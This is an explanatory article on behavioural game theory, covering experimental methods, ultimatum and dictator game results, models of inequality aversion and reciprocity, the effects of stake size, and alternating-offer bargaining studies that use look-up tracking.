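# Behavioural game theory: bargaining, bluffing, risk aversion and the formation of prices in experiments

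## What behavioural game theory is and how its experiments work

Behavioural game theory is a branch of economics that studies how people behave when the result of a choice depends on what others choose. Researchers in the field pay volunteers to play simple games, compare their play with the predictions of mathematical game theory, and revise the theory where the two disagree. Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wrote the field's standard accounts, the article *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (1997) and the book *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003).

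Mathematical game theory is older than behavioural game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its founding book in 1944, and John Nash added the idea of equilibrium a few years later. Economists used it to study auctions, contracts, bargaining and competition among a few large firms, mostly by working out what a perfectly rational player would do. Camerer objected in 1997 that much of this work had "a disturbingly low ratio of careful observation to theorizing".

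### The basic concepts

A game has four parts, which Crawford (2018), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, lists as the players, the decisions open to each, the way those decisions combine into an outcome, and the players' preferences over outcomes. Payoffs are the numbers that stand for these preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, probably the best-known game of all, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Camerer gives it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

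| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is a single choice to cooperate or defect. In a game with several moves, it must cover every situation the player might meet. For example, if a seller names one price, a shopper's strategy could be to buy at any price up to $40 and walk out at anything higher.

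A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating alone would see their payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation pays both players more, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Some games have several equilibria. In a game economists call the battle of the sexes, two players each pick A or B. If they pick the same letter, both get nothing. If they pick different letters, the one with B gets 6 and the one with A gets 2. Both outcomes in which the letters differ are equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which they pick B. In a third equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, meaning that they choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other player picks B with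 probability *q*. Picking A then earns 2*q* on average, and picking B earns 6(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 3/4, so a player facing such an opponent has no reason to prefer either letter. If both pick B with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing. Each then earns 1.5 on average, less than the 2 that the worse-off player gets in the other two equilibria.

Backward induction solves a game from its last move back to its first. For example, Ann might offer Ben a share of $10. If Ben refuses, the sum shrinks to $6 and Ben makes an offer. If Ann refuses that, the sum shrinks to $2 and Ann makes a final offer, and both get nothing if Ben refuses it. Assuming each cares only about their own money, Ben would accept a cent in the last round, so Ann can expect nearly $2 if the game gets that far. In the second round Ben must therefore offer Ann about $2, and keeps $4. Ann can foresee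 this, and so should offer Ben about $4 at the start and keep $6.

Private information is something that affects payoffs and that one player knows but the other does not. Camerer describes a bidding problem by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that shows how it can mislead players. The owner of a firm knows its value, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer knows only that range, but would manage the firm better, so it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The buyer names a price, and the owner sells if the price is above the firm's value. A bid of $60 succeeds only when the firm is worth less than $60. Such firms are worth $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. Every other positive bid also loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Subjects, including business executives and Caltech undergraduates, typically bid between $50 and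 $75, and they still overbid after 20 rounds of practice.

### Camerer's programme

Camerer's 1997 recipe for behavioural game theory has three steps. The researcher starts with a game, or a situation outside the laboratory, in which standard theory makes a bold prediction from one or two principles. If people behave differently, the researcher looks for plausible explanations and then extends the formal theory to include them. Simple games suit the first step because, when a prediction fails, only a few principles could be at fault.

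The prisoner's dilemma illustrates all three. Theory predicts that both players defect, but experimental subjects cooperate more than predicted. A plausible explanation is that people repay kindness, an idea that the economist Matthew Rabin put into mathematical form in 1993. In a simplified version, a player's utility is *v*(*x*₁) + *a*·*v*(*x*₂), where *x*₁ is the player's own money, *x*₂ is the other's, and *v* is the value of money. The weight *a* is positive towards someone who has been kind and negative towards someone who has been mean, and these feelings count for less as the sums grow. For small stakes, mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium. The extended theory also makes the new prediction that players should defect more often when their partner had no choice but to cooperate, because there is no kindness to repay.

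Researchers cannot always take the third step right away. Camerer and Dan Lovallo gave 14 subjects the choice of entering a market or staying out. In one version the six top-ranked entrants would share $50 and every other entrant would lose $10, so eleven entrants would bring total profit to zero. When chance decided the ranking, the number of entrants usually fell one or two short of that. When a trivia quiz decided it, one or two too many entered, and the average entrant lost money. The subjects correctly forecast the overcrowding, but the entrants all expected to do better than average. Overconfidence seems to be the explanation, but Camerer conceded in 1997 that nobody knew how to build it into formal game theory.

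Camerer's 2003 book extends the analysis of rational play to include emotion, mistakes, limited foresight, players' doubts about how clever the others are, and learning. Its chapters cover simple games of division and trust, mixed strategies, bargaining, games that test how many steps ahead people reason, learning, coordination, and signalling and reputation. It ends with ten open research questions. It has no chapter on auctions or asset markets, although its introduction touches on both.

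Behavioural game theory is intended to repair game theory, including where its predictions are only partly wrong. Camerer gives the example of a rug seller facing a tourist who might value a rug at anything from $10 to $1,000. Game theory predicts what price the seller should open with and how fast the seller should lower it. In laboratory versions, the opening prices differ from the prediction, but sellers cut their prices at very nearly the predicted rate.

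Camerer thought it only a small exaggeration to say that in most games where people gain experience, equilibrium is "never reached immediately and always reached eventually". This supports the standard theory less than it seems to, since a theory of equilibrium alone does not explain the early rounds or how play moves from there to equilibrium.

### How the experiments work

Predictions in game theory depend heavily on who moves when, what each player knows, and what each knows about the other's knowledge. Crawford argues that this gives laboratory experiments a decisive advantage for most questions, because researchers can rarely observe these details in the field, let alone control them. An experiment on the battle of the sexes by Russell Cooper and colleagues, reported by Camerer, shows that even a small detail can matter. When the players chose simultaneously, 62% of row players and 65%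 of column players picked B, roughly as the mixed equilibrium predicts. The experimenters then had the row player choose first, without revealing the choice. Column players knew no more about the row player's choice than before, so by the usual reasoning nothing should have changed. But 88% of row players now picked B, and 70% of column players gave way and picked A. A field researcher who didn't know who had moved first would have had trouble explaining these results.

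It is hard to observe what a good is worth to someone. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, addressed this with induced value, the subject of *Experimental economics* (1976). Subjects trade tokens that are worthless in themselves but that the experimenter promises to redeem for cash. Suppose a buyer can redeem a first token for $5 and a second for $3. At a price of $4, the buyer gains $1 on the first but would lose $1 on the second, and so should buy only one. In general, if *q* tokens redeem for *R*(*q*) and the price is *p*, the buyer earns *R*(*q*) − *pq* and should stop when one more token would add less than *p* to the redemption value. The experimenter therefore knows the market demand exactly, assuming only that people prefer more money to less. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) argues that there is nothing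 peculiar about valuing tokens this way, because a share in a company is also worth having only for the claims that come with it.

Smith acknowledged that induced value has limits. Trading takes effort, so experimenters often add a small commission (5 cents in two of Smith's own markets). Subjects may also enjoy the game for its own sake, or care what others earn. Market experimenters usually deal with envy and generosity by telling subjects only their own payoffs. Bargaining experimenters often cannot do this, because subjects' feelings about the other side's share are part of what they want to study. A redemption value also does not determine how a subject feels about risk. Crawford (2002), in *Economics 207, Experimental Economics*, writes that designers can control such a preference, measure it or make an assumption about it.

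Experimenters pay subjects real money, in amounts that depend on what the subjects do. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, explains that this is because the experiments test economic theory, which predicts what people will do when faced with given payoffs, not what they will say they would do. Cash is convenient because everyone values it and wants more of it. To save money, and to stop subjects from taking more risks as their winnings build up, experimenters sometimes pay for only one randomly chosen round and tell subjects this beforehand.

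Whether payment changes behaviour depends on the task. Croson cites a review of 31 experiments, which found that rewards nearly always reduced the scatter of choices around the predicted outcome. Other reviews found that average behaviour changed in some tasks but not in others. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, describes a case where payment made a large difference. When people divided real money with a stranger, they offered far more equal splits if the stranger could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing than if the stranger had to accept it. With imaginary money the two sets of offers were much more alike, presumably because looking generous cost nothing.

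Economists deliberately keep instructions abstract. They have subjects choose "option A" where a psychologist might have them go to court, and put tokens into accounts instead of cleaning up a city's water. Croson gives three reasons for this: the theory is supposed to hold in any setting with the same payoffs, people's differing views of courts would add noise, and shared views would push everyone's choices the same way. But abstract wording can make a problem harder. In a well-known puzzle, most subjects choose the wrong cards to turn over when checking a rule about letters and numbers, but Niederle notes that they do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking. Some failures in abstract games may likewise come from the wording, though Niederle still advises against realistic settings unless there is a clear reason for one.

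Most experiments repeat the game because researchers want to see whether people learn. But repeating it with the same partner would create a different game, since players could punish, reward or build a reputation. So experimenters draw anonymous pairs from a larger group and change the partners every round. Those who want to study first reactions, as Crawford does, also withhold the results until the end. Economists almost never deceive their subjects because, as Croson explains, the theory assumes that players believe what they are told about how actions lead to payoffs.

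This much control lets a researcher isolate the cause of a mistake. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa simplified the company-buying problem so that the firm had two equally likely values, 20 and 120. A bid of 20 buys the firm only if its value is 20, for a profit of 10. A bid of 120 buys the firm at either value, and either loses 90 or gains 60. Subjects often took this bad gamble. They may have struggled with the arithmetic of two cases, or with thinking about cases that might not happen. In a second version, both firms existed for certain and a single bid applied to both, which kept the two cases but removed the uncertainty. After comparing the two versions, the researchers concluded that people find hypothetical events harder to reason about than real ones.

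### Students and small stakes

College students playing for a couple of hours for modest sums may not tell us much about companies or diplomats. Camerer accepts this concern, but sees it as a reason to run richer experiments, with teams, communication, complex settings and players who are replaced by successors, rather than as an argument against experiments in general. Experimenters had already tried larger sums, which usually made little difference.

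A guessing game that Camerer ran with many groups for a $20 prize gives some evidence on whether it matters who plays. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to 70% of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name zero, since no other number equals 70% of itself. The average guess was 24 among portfolio managers, 27 among economists with doctorates and 38 among chief executives and other company heads. Caltech students averaged 22 and students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 42. Quadrupling the prize moved guesses only slightly towards zero. The results show no sign that seniority leads people to play the equilibrium, though this is a single game and the professional groups had only 16 to 26 people each. A survey by Guillaume Fréchette, which Niederle quotes, found that experiments with professionals and with students often lead to qualitatively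 similar conclusions. It also found exceptions, such as experienced traders of sports cards, who are less prone than others to overvalue what they already own.

Smith answered the charge of unrealism more bluntly, arguing that if the theory also omits the feature missing from the experiment, the complaint applies equally to both, and that without field evidence that the feature matters, the complaint is speculation. This defends experiments as tests of theory, but it does not show that their results will carry over to real markets or negotiations. Al-Ubaydli and List argue in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions about this require many more field experiments. Niederle suggests using the laboratory to find out which mechanism produces an outcome, and the field to measure how strong a preference is in a particular population. By that rule, experiments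 with students can help show why bargainers with hidden information fail to agree, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular union will strike.

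## Take-it-or-leave-it offers and the rejection of unfair ones

The simplest kind of bargaining consists of one offer and one answer. Camerer encountered an example on a cruise with friends. A photographer took their picture without being asked as they boarded, then tried to sell it to them for $5 at the end of the trip. They pointed out that the picture was worthless to the photographer, and one of them offered $1. The photographer refused. Several other groups nearby were deciding whether to pay $5 for their own pictures, and all of them would have wanted the same discount.

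A posted price like this is a proposal for dividing a surplus. Suppose the picture was worth $8 to the group. A price of $5 gives the photographer $5 and the group $3, while a price of $1 gives the photographer $1 and the group $7. If they fail to agree, the $8 is lost. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money, often $10, and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on it in 1982. Most real negotiations are longer, but Camerer regards the game as a model of the final stage of many negotiations, such as the last minutes before a strike or talks on the courthouse steps.

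### The selfish prediction and the usual results

By backward induction, the game works like the last round of the bargaining between Ann and Ben. A selfish responder accepts even a cent, so a selfish proposer offers a cent or nothing and keeps the rest.

The game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $4, and the proposer offers exactly $4. The proposer would earn nothing by offering less, and the responder cannot get more than $4 by changing plans. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because a selfish responder would not carry out the threat to refuse low offers, since refusing an offer of $1, for example, would cost the responder $1.

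In experiments, responders do carry out the threat to reject low offers. Camerer found in his 1997 review that proposers typically offer 40–50% of the money, and that responders refuse offers of less than 20% about half the time. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from experiments in seven countries. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, fewer than 4% were below 20%, and almost none were above half.

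Anthropologists who ran the game in small-scale societies in Africa, the Amazon, Papua New Guinea, Indonesia and Mongolia found more variety. In some of these societies, proposers offered little and responders accepted almost everything. Even the least generous groups offered more than a quarter of the total on average, however, so Camerer overstated the result when he remarked that these were the only known populations who behave exactly as game theory predicts.

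### Generosity or fear of refusal

A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 may be generous, or may just be afraid of a refusal. If responders refuse an offer of $2 half the time, a proposer who makes that offer earns $4 on average. If nine responders in ten accept an offer of $4, the proposer earns $5.40 on average. So even a purely selfish proposer who knows how responders behave should make the more generous offer.

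To separate the two motives, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. Fear of refusal cannot affect this choice, so a selfish dictator gives nothing. In a review by Christoph Engel, dictators gave away 28% of the money on average and 36% gave nothing (cited in Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*).

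Both motives therefore seem to matter. Most dictators give something even though they have no refusal to fear, but they give much less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. The averages probably understate how many people fear refusal, because over a third of dictators keep everything while offers of nothing are rare in ultimatum games. The balance between the two motives may also vary by country. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) combined 96 observations of the ultimatum game with 144 of the dictator game, and found that offers in the two games were less likely to differ detectably in poorer countries. Proposers in those countries may worry less about refusal, or the data may have been too sparse to show a difference.

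### Ten thousand classroom games

Most ultimatum experiments have had a few dozen to a few hundred pairs of players, which is too few to show the fine detail of how acceptance changes with the offer. Lin, Camerer and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, obtained a much larger sample from MobLab, a company whose software lets teachers run standard economic games in class. They analysed 10,507 plays of the ultimatum game between 2013 and 2017, about half of them one-shot games and the rest games in which the same pair played repeatedly. (Their paper also covers classroom markets, which a later section describes.)

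As in earlier experiments, offers bunched at multiples of ten, most of all at 50%, and responders accepted larger offers more often. The acceptance rate jumped at exactly 50%, by 16.3 percentage points in one-shot games and by 26.2 points in repeated ones. It did not change significantly for offers slightly above half.

Response times showed a similar break. In one-shot games, responders took 7.1 seconds on average to answer an offer of 50% and 10.7 seconds to answer one of 49%. People generally take longest over choices they are nearly indifferent about. In these data, acceptances became quicker as offers rose above 40%, and rejections became quicker as offers fell below 35%. The slower responses to 49% therefore suggest that responders were less sure about it than about an equal split, though the two offers differed by only one unit in a hundred.

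In the first round of the standard version, offers averaged 35% overall, with 25–30% in Spain and 36–37% in Canada and the southern and western United States. The researchers attributed about 87% of the variation in offers to differences between countries rather than within them. They attributed 43% of the variation in acceptance rates to differences between countries, or 31% after allowing for the size of the offers, and no country's acceptance rate stood out significantly.

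The Spanish result may reflect the curriculum more than the country, because all the Spanish players were taking game theory. Across the whole sample, students in game theory classes offered over five percentage points less than students in introductory economics, who offered 40%. The data cannot show whether the classes made students less generous or attracted less generous students. But countries still differed when the researchers analysed game theory classes and other classes separately.

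One explanation for such differences is that proposers and responders in a country share an idea of what is acceptable. If so, responders should accept a given offer more readily where offers are low. The correlation across the study's ten regions was −0.53, which is in the predicted direction, but with so few regions a correlation of that size could well be chance.

Most of these students played for no money. Lin and colleagues found course documents for 58 of the 490 sessions and saw no significant difference between students who got nothing, students who got credit for taking part and students whose grades depended on their results. Too few classes used cash to draw any conclusion about playing for money. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had worked for MobLab or owned part of it.

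The lack of payment may make an equal split more popular. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment with 1,195 people, in which choices about imaginary money clustered more tightly around the equal split than choices about a real £1. The same happened in a smaller experiment with £5. Some of the bunching of classroom offers at 50% may therefore be due to the lack of payment. Recipients in dictator games cannot refuse an offer, so the results don't establish whether the lack of payment also affects the jump in acceptance. Lin and colleagues looked for the jump in data from a 1991 four-country experiment that paid its subjects, but found one of only 4.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The jump is well established for unpaid students, but less so for people playing for real money.

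### Inequality aversion

Rejections show that responders care about something besides their own money, and theorists have tried to write down what it is. The best-known attempt is Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, a dislike of earning less, or more, than the other player. If a player earns *x* and the other earns *y*, the player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

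The weight *a* measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and *b* measures something like guilt, the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *a* is at least as large as *b*, since people mind being behind more, and that *b* is at least zero and below 1. Someone with *b* equal to 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar.

Suppose the pie is 1 and the proposer offers a share *s* of less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting gives a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below

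*a* / (1 + 2*a*)

For *a* = 1/2 this is one quarter. Such a responder refuses $2 out of $10, because the $6 gap takes away 3 units of utility and leaves −1, but accepts $3, where the gap is $4 and the utility is 1. Equivalently, the responder will give up $1 if that costs the other player at least $3. Refusing $2.50 out of $10 is exactly at this ratio, since it costs the responder $2.50 and the proposer $7.50.

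The threshold rises with envy but never reaches one half. It is 20% for *a* = 1/3, 30% for *a* = 3/4 and about 44% for *a* = 4. Inequality-averse responders always accept half or more, since they could remove an inequality in their favour only by destroying the whole pie.

The model also explains the offers. When a proposer who is ahead gives away a dollar, the gap shrinks by two dollars, so proposers with *b* above 1/2 gain by giving and offer an equal split. The others offer as little as they think the responder will accept. They usually do not know the responder's *a*, so they weigh a larger share against a higher risk of refusal. These predictions fit the absence of offers above half, the scarcity of very low ones and the fall in rejections as offers rise.

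The model fits the dictator game less well. Because the recipient cannot refuse, it predicts that a dictator with *b* below 1/2 will give nothing and one with *b* above 1/2 will give half, yet many people give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that explaining some dictators' behaviour requires a version in which guilt does not grow in proportion to the gap. They kept the simple formula because it could account for results in many games, including markets where competition makes people who care about fairness behave as if they were selfish.

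### Reciprocity and fairness equilibrium

In Rabin's model of reciprocity, illustrated earlier with the prisoner's dilemma, a player's concern for the other's money depends on how kind or mean the other has been. A fairness equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' utility includes this concern.

Camerer considers chicken the best game for telling fairness from self-interest. Two players each choose whether to dare or give way. If both dare, each loses $4. If only one dares, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets $1. Leaving mixed strategies aside, the Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player dares. At small stakes, the fairness equilibria are the other two outcomes. When both give way, each passes up $2 so that the other can have $1, and each repays the other's kindness by not taking advantage of it. When both dare,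 each could avoid the loss by giving way but would rather lose $4 than let a hostile opponent win $3. Camerer cites an experiment in which the fairness equilibria were far more common than the Nash equilibria.

Reciprocity models predict that responders in the ultimatum game will refuse low offers to repay the proposer's unkindness. Inequality aversion also predicts these refusals, so it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using ordinary ultimatum games.

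Sally Blount tested whether responders object only to uneven payoffs or also to the proposer's intentions. She compared responders who received an uneven offer from a proposer who stood to gain with responders who received the same offer from a chance device. If responders care only about who ends up with what, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the source should make no difference. In Rabin's model the source should matter, because nobody has treated the responder unkindly when chance sets the offer. Responders were more willing to accept uneven offers when they came from the chance device, as Rabin's model predicts. Other experiments also show that rejections depend on what else the proposer could have offered, including whether an equal split was possible.

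But reciprocity does not explain every rejection either. In one experiment in *Fairness is based on quality, not just quantity*, some offers left the responder with the less desirable coins. Responders refused these offers more often when they came from a person than from a computer, but some refused the computer's offers too. Those responders could hardly have been punishing greed, so they probably disliked the inequality itself.

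Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out of their model for practical reasons. Rabin's model requires a more difficult kind of game theory, in which utility depends on beliefs, and its original form covers only two-player games written as a single table. Fehr and Schmidt's simpler model is therefore easier to apply to markets and groups, but it does not account for Blount's finding.

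### The jump at an equal split

Neither model predicts the jump in acceptance that Lin and colleagues found at 50%. With a pie of 100, a responder with *a* = 1/2 gets a utility of 50 from an offer of 50, and 48 from an offer of 49, which leaves a gap of 2. Rejecting gives 0, so a responder would refuse 49 only if *a* were more than 24.5. Even the very envious responder with *a* = 4 accepts anything above 44. Inequality aversion could produce the jump only if a large group of responders had enormous values of *a* and hardly anyone had slightly lower values. Reciprocity has the same difficulty if an offer of 49 is only slightly less kind than an offer of 50.

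Concern for social image could produce a jump, as James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim showed for dictators in 2009. Suppose people want others to think them fair, and others count only an exactly equal split as fair. A dictator inclined to give 45% would then get little credit, but would get full credit for giving 50%. Many people who would otherwise give slightly less than half will therefore give exactly half, which creates a spike at 50% and a gap just below it.

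If onlookers divide proposers into fair and unfair, a responder may do so too, and would then see 49% as an unfair offer from someone who could easily have made a fair one. The responder may want to punish the proposer or avoid being seen accepting unfair treatment. Lin and colleagues considered their results consistent with models of this type, but their data include no measure of what players thought of each other. Another possible explanation is that an equal split is easy to recognise and takes little thought, which would also account for the quick answers. An experiment that varied who could see the offer and the reply would help to decide between these explanations.

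Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, explains the large number of equal offers with a model in which people become angry at anyone who turns out to be less than minimally altruistic. The model does not rely on onlookers, and he argues that it explains these offers with more plausible parameter values than Fehr and Schmidt's model needs.

### Very large stakes

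Early experiments found that raising the stakes changed behaviour surprisingly little, although a responder who would refuse $1 out of $10 in protest might think differently about refusing $1 million out of $10 million. When Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith raised the amount to be divided from $10 to $100, the results were much the same, and a couple of students turned down $30. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999) reported an Indonesian experiment with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders there became more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose, but proposers barely changed their offers.

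A common weakness of these experiments was that proposers rarely make low offers, so researchers seldom saw a responder choose between taking a large sum and rejecting an unfair offer. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed a version that encouraged low offers and ran it in villages in north-east India, with 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees to divide (about $0.41 to $410). The largest sum was about a year's income. Proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew, yet responders refused only one offer in 24 at the largest stake, compared with more than a quarter at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income.

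*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a short commentary on the experiment, questions whether it was ethical to show poor villagers a month's or a year's income and then nudge them towards offers that made them more likely to lose it.

The Indian results count against Fehr and Schmidt's formula in its simple form. Multiplying the pie by 1,000 multiplies every term in the formula by 1,000, so a responder with *a* = 1/2 should refuse any offer below a quarter of the pie, however large the pie is. Fehr and Schmidt noted that responders still often refused low offers at fairly high stakes, but the Indonesian responders became more willing to accept a given share as the pie grew, which the formula also does not predict. Rabin's model fits these results better because feelings about kindness count for less as the money grows, so responders should eventually stop refusing. They seem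 to do so only at very high stakes, if a month's income is not enough, and the evidence for the highest stake comes from only 24 decisions in one unusual design.

Offers depend less on stakes than rejections do. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on the share that proposers offered in the ultimatum game, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. In the dictator game, larger stakes reduced giving by 0.14 standard deviations, and by more where the stakes differed more. People seem to become slightly less generous as generosity becomes more expensive. In the ultimatum game, proposers also lose more if their offer is refused, and caution about that loss may cancel out the temptation to keep more.

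## Bargaining over several rounds and how far ahead people look

An ultimatum game ends at the first refusal, but in most negotiations a bargainer who refuses an offer can make a counteroffer. Both sides usually lose something by delaying, for example because fruit rots or lawyers charge by the hour. Economists represent this with a game of alternating offers, like the one between Ann and Ben, in which the amount to be divided shrinks and the players swap roles after every refusal. Ingolf Ståhl studied versions with a fixed last round, and in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved a version with no last round.

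### Solving the game backwards

Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, used a game with three rounds and pies of $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25. Player 1 makes the offer in rounds 1 and 3, and player 2 makes it in round 2. If both care only about their own money, the solution starts from the end:

- In round 3, $1.25 remains. As in an ultimatum game, player 1 can expect to keep almost all of it.
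- In round 2, $2.50 remains. Player 1 would refuse anything below $1.25, so player 2 has to offer $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25.
- In round 1, the pie is $5.00. Player 2 can get $1.25 by waiting, so player 1 offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75.

In general, the opening offer equals the second pie minus the third. The size of the first pie doesn't matter as long as it is large enough. Player 1 therefore has to think about the second and third pies, although the theory predicts that the players will never divide them.

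With the same rate of shrinkage, the equilibrium offer depends heavily on the number of rounds. It is almost nothing with one round, $2.50 with two, $1.25 with three and about $1.88 with four. The swings get smaller as rounds are added, and the offer settles at $1.67 in Rubinstein's game, which has no last round. Let *d* be the discount factor, the fraction of the pie that survives a round of delay, and let *x* be the share that a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer for a pie *d* times as large, and so can expect *dx*. The proposer must therefore offer *dx* and keeps *x* = 1 − *dx*, so *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). When *d* is 1/2, the proposer keeps two thirds. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, points out that the advantage of moving first disappears and the split approaches half each as less of the pie is lost to delay.

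### The early dispute

Experimenters in the 1980s disagreed about whether people bargain like this. Werner Güth and his colleagues, who had run the first ultimatum experiment, thought that ideas of justice overrode strategic strength. Güth and Reinhard Tietz wrote that equilibrium "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable", a passage Zwick and Mak quote in *Gaming with Fairness*.

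Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*. The results of their two-round game contradicted the idea that bargainers split the pie equally. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel got the same result with two rounds in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, but the results of their longer games did not fit Rubinstein's theory.

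Ken Binmore and his co-workers argued that people who meet an unfamiliar game start with an equal split because it is an obvious compromise. With enough practice and incentive, they notice who has the stronger position, adjust their offers, and may then describe the new division as fair. A 2007 experiment by Binmore's group supports this account. Subjects first played against robots that steered them towards a particular outcome, such as an equal split. When they then played each other, they began with the outcome they were used to and gradually moved to a Nash equilibrium.

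Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that equilibrium predicted offers poorly. They also found that disadvantageous counteroffers, in which a player refuses an offer and then proposes a split that gives them less money, were common. Suppose player 1 offers $1.50 out of $5.00, and player 2 refuses and proposes an equal split of the remaining $2.50. Player 2 can now get only $1.25. Nobody who cared only about money and thought ahead would make this counteroffer, but a player with inequality aversion might, since $1.25 each can be preferable to $1.50 against the other player's $3.50.

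Ochs and Roth reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found a similar pattern, including in experiments whose authors had disagreed with each other. They concluded that the players cared about more than money. According to Zwick and Mak, Ochs and Roth thought that bargainers dislike unfair treatment and look for the least that both sides will accept, but not that bargainers try to be fair.

Another, simpler explanation for disadvantageous counteroffers is that player 2 may have refused the $1.50 without noticing how small the next pie would be. Generous opening offers also have more than one possible explanation. A selfish player 1 who looks only one round ahead would treat round 2 as the end of the game and expect player 2 to keep the whole $2.50 there. They would therefore offer $2.50, as would someone who wanted an equal split.

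### Looking inside the boxes

Camerer and Johnson, working with Talia Rymon and Sankar Sen, tried to resolve the ambiguity by recording what players looked at. The computer screen showed the three rounds, with the size of each pie hidden in a box that opened only while the player's cursor was on it. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked at no cost, and the software logged the order and length of every look. Players could not take notes, and the pies varied slightly from game to game so that they could not rely on memory.

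Someone who solves the game backwards should open the third box first, then compare the third with the second, and then move to the first. Untrained players did almost the reverse. Crawford (2006), in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, reports that they spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first pie, 20–30% on the second and only 5–10% on the third, and mostly moved forwards through the rounds. Camerer put the share of trials in which players never opened the second box at 19%, and the third at 10%. (Crawford gives the same percentages as shares of subjects, not trials.)

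Players' opening offers averaged $2.11, between the equilibrium offer of $1.25 and the equal split of $2.50. Responders accepted nearly 90% of them. Camerer suggested that ignoring later rounds might be sensible, since players seldom reached them. But the later pies matter even if play ends in the first round, because they determine what a responder could gain by refusing.

Some economists object to using evidence about which boxes players open. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2005 that economic theory is about decisions, so only decisions can test it. Crawford replies that an equilibrium offer depends on the second and third pies, whatever the players feel about fairness. Someone who never opens those boxes cannot be working out the equilibrium, even if their offer happens to match it, and there is no reason to expect it to keep matching when the pies change. Unopened boxes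 therefore rule out explanations that combine unusual tastes with perfect foresight.

Inferring how players think from the order in which they open the boxes requires a stronger assumption, because a player could open them in any order, memorise the amounts and then reason backwards. However, players who had been taught backward induction looked at the pies in nearly the expected backward order, although nobody had taught them how to search. Untrained players who looked at later rounds more often also made and accepted offers closer to equilibrium, but this link was weak.

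Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, describes the untrained players as a mixture of types. Some treated round 1 as an ultimatum game, some looked one round ahead, and some looked two rounds ahead, which is enough to find the equilibrium in this game.

### Robots and training

The researchers also tried to measure how much of the generosity was due to fairness and how much to limited foresight. They had subjects play against a computer, and told them that it would play like a rational player interested only in its own money. People presumably have no wish to be fair to a computer and need not fear that it will take offence. After four rounds of this, the same subjects received brief training in backward induction and continued against the computer. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, give the average offers:

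| Condition | Average offer out of $5.00 |
|---|---|
| Untrained players to each other | $2.11 |
| Untrained players to a robot | $1.84 |
| Trained players to a robot | $1.22 |
| Equilibrium | $1.25 |

Offers fell by only 27 cents when the partner was a robot, but they should have fallen to about $1.25 if fairness were the only reason for generosity. Training brought them down another 62 cents, to just below equilibrium. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in another version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, concluded that inequality aversion and reciprocity could not explain the results if players were otherwise in equilibrium. Players also learned backward induction quickly, which weakens the claim that people are incapable of it.

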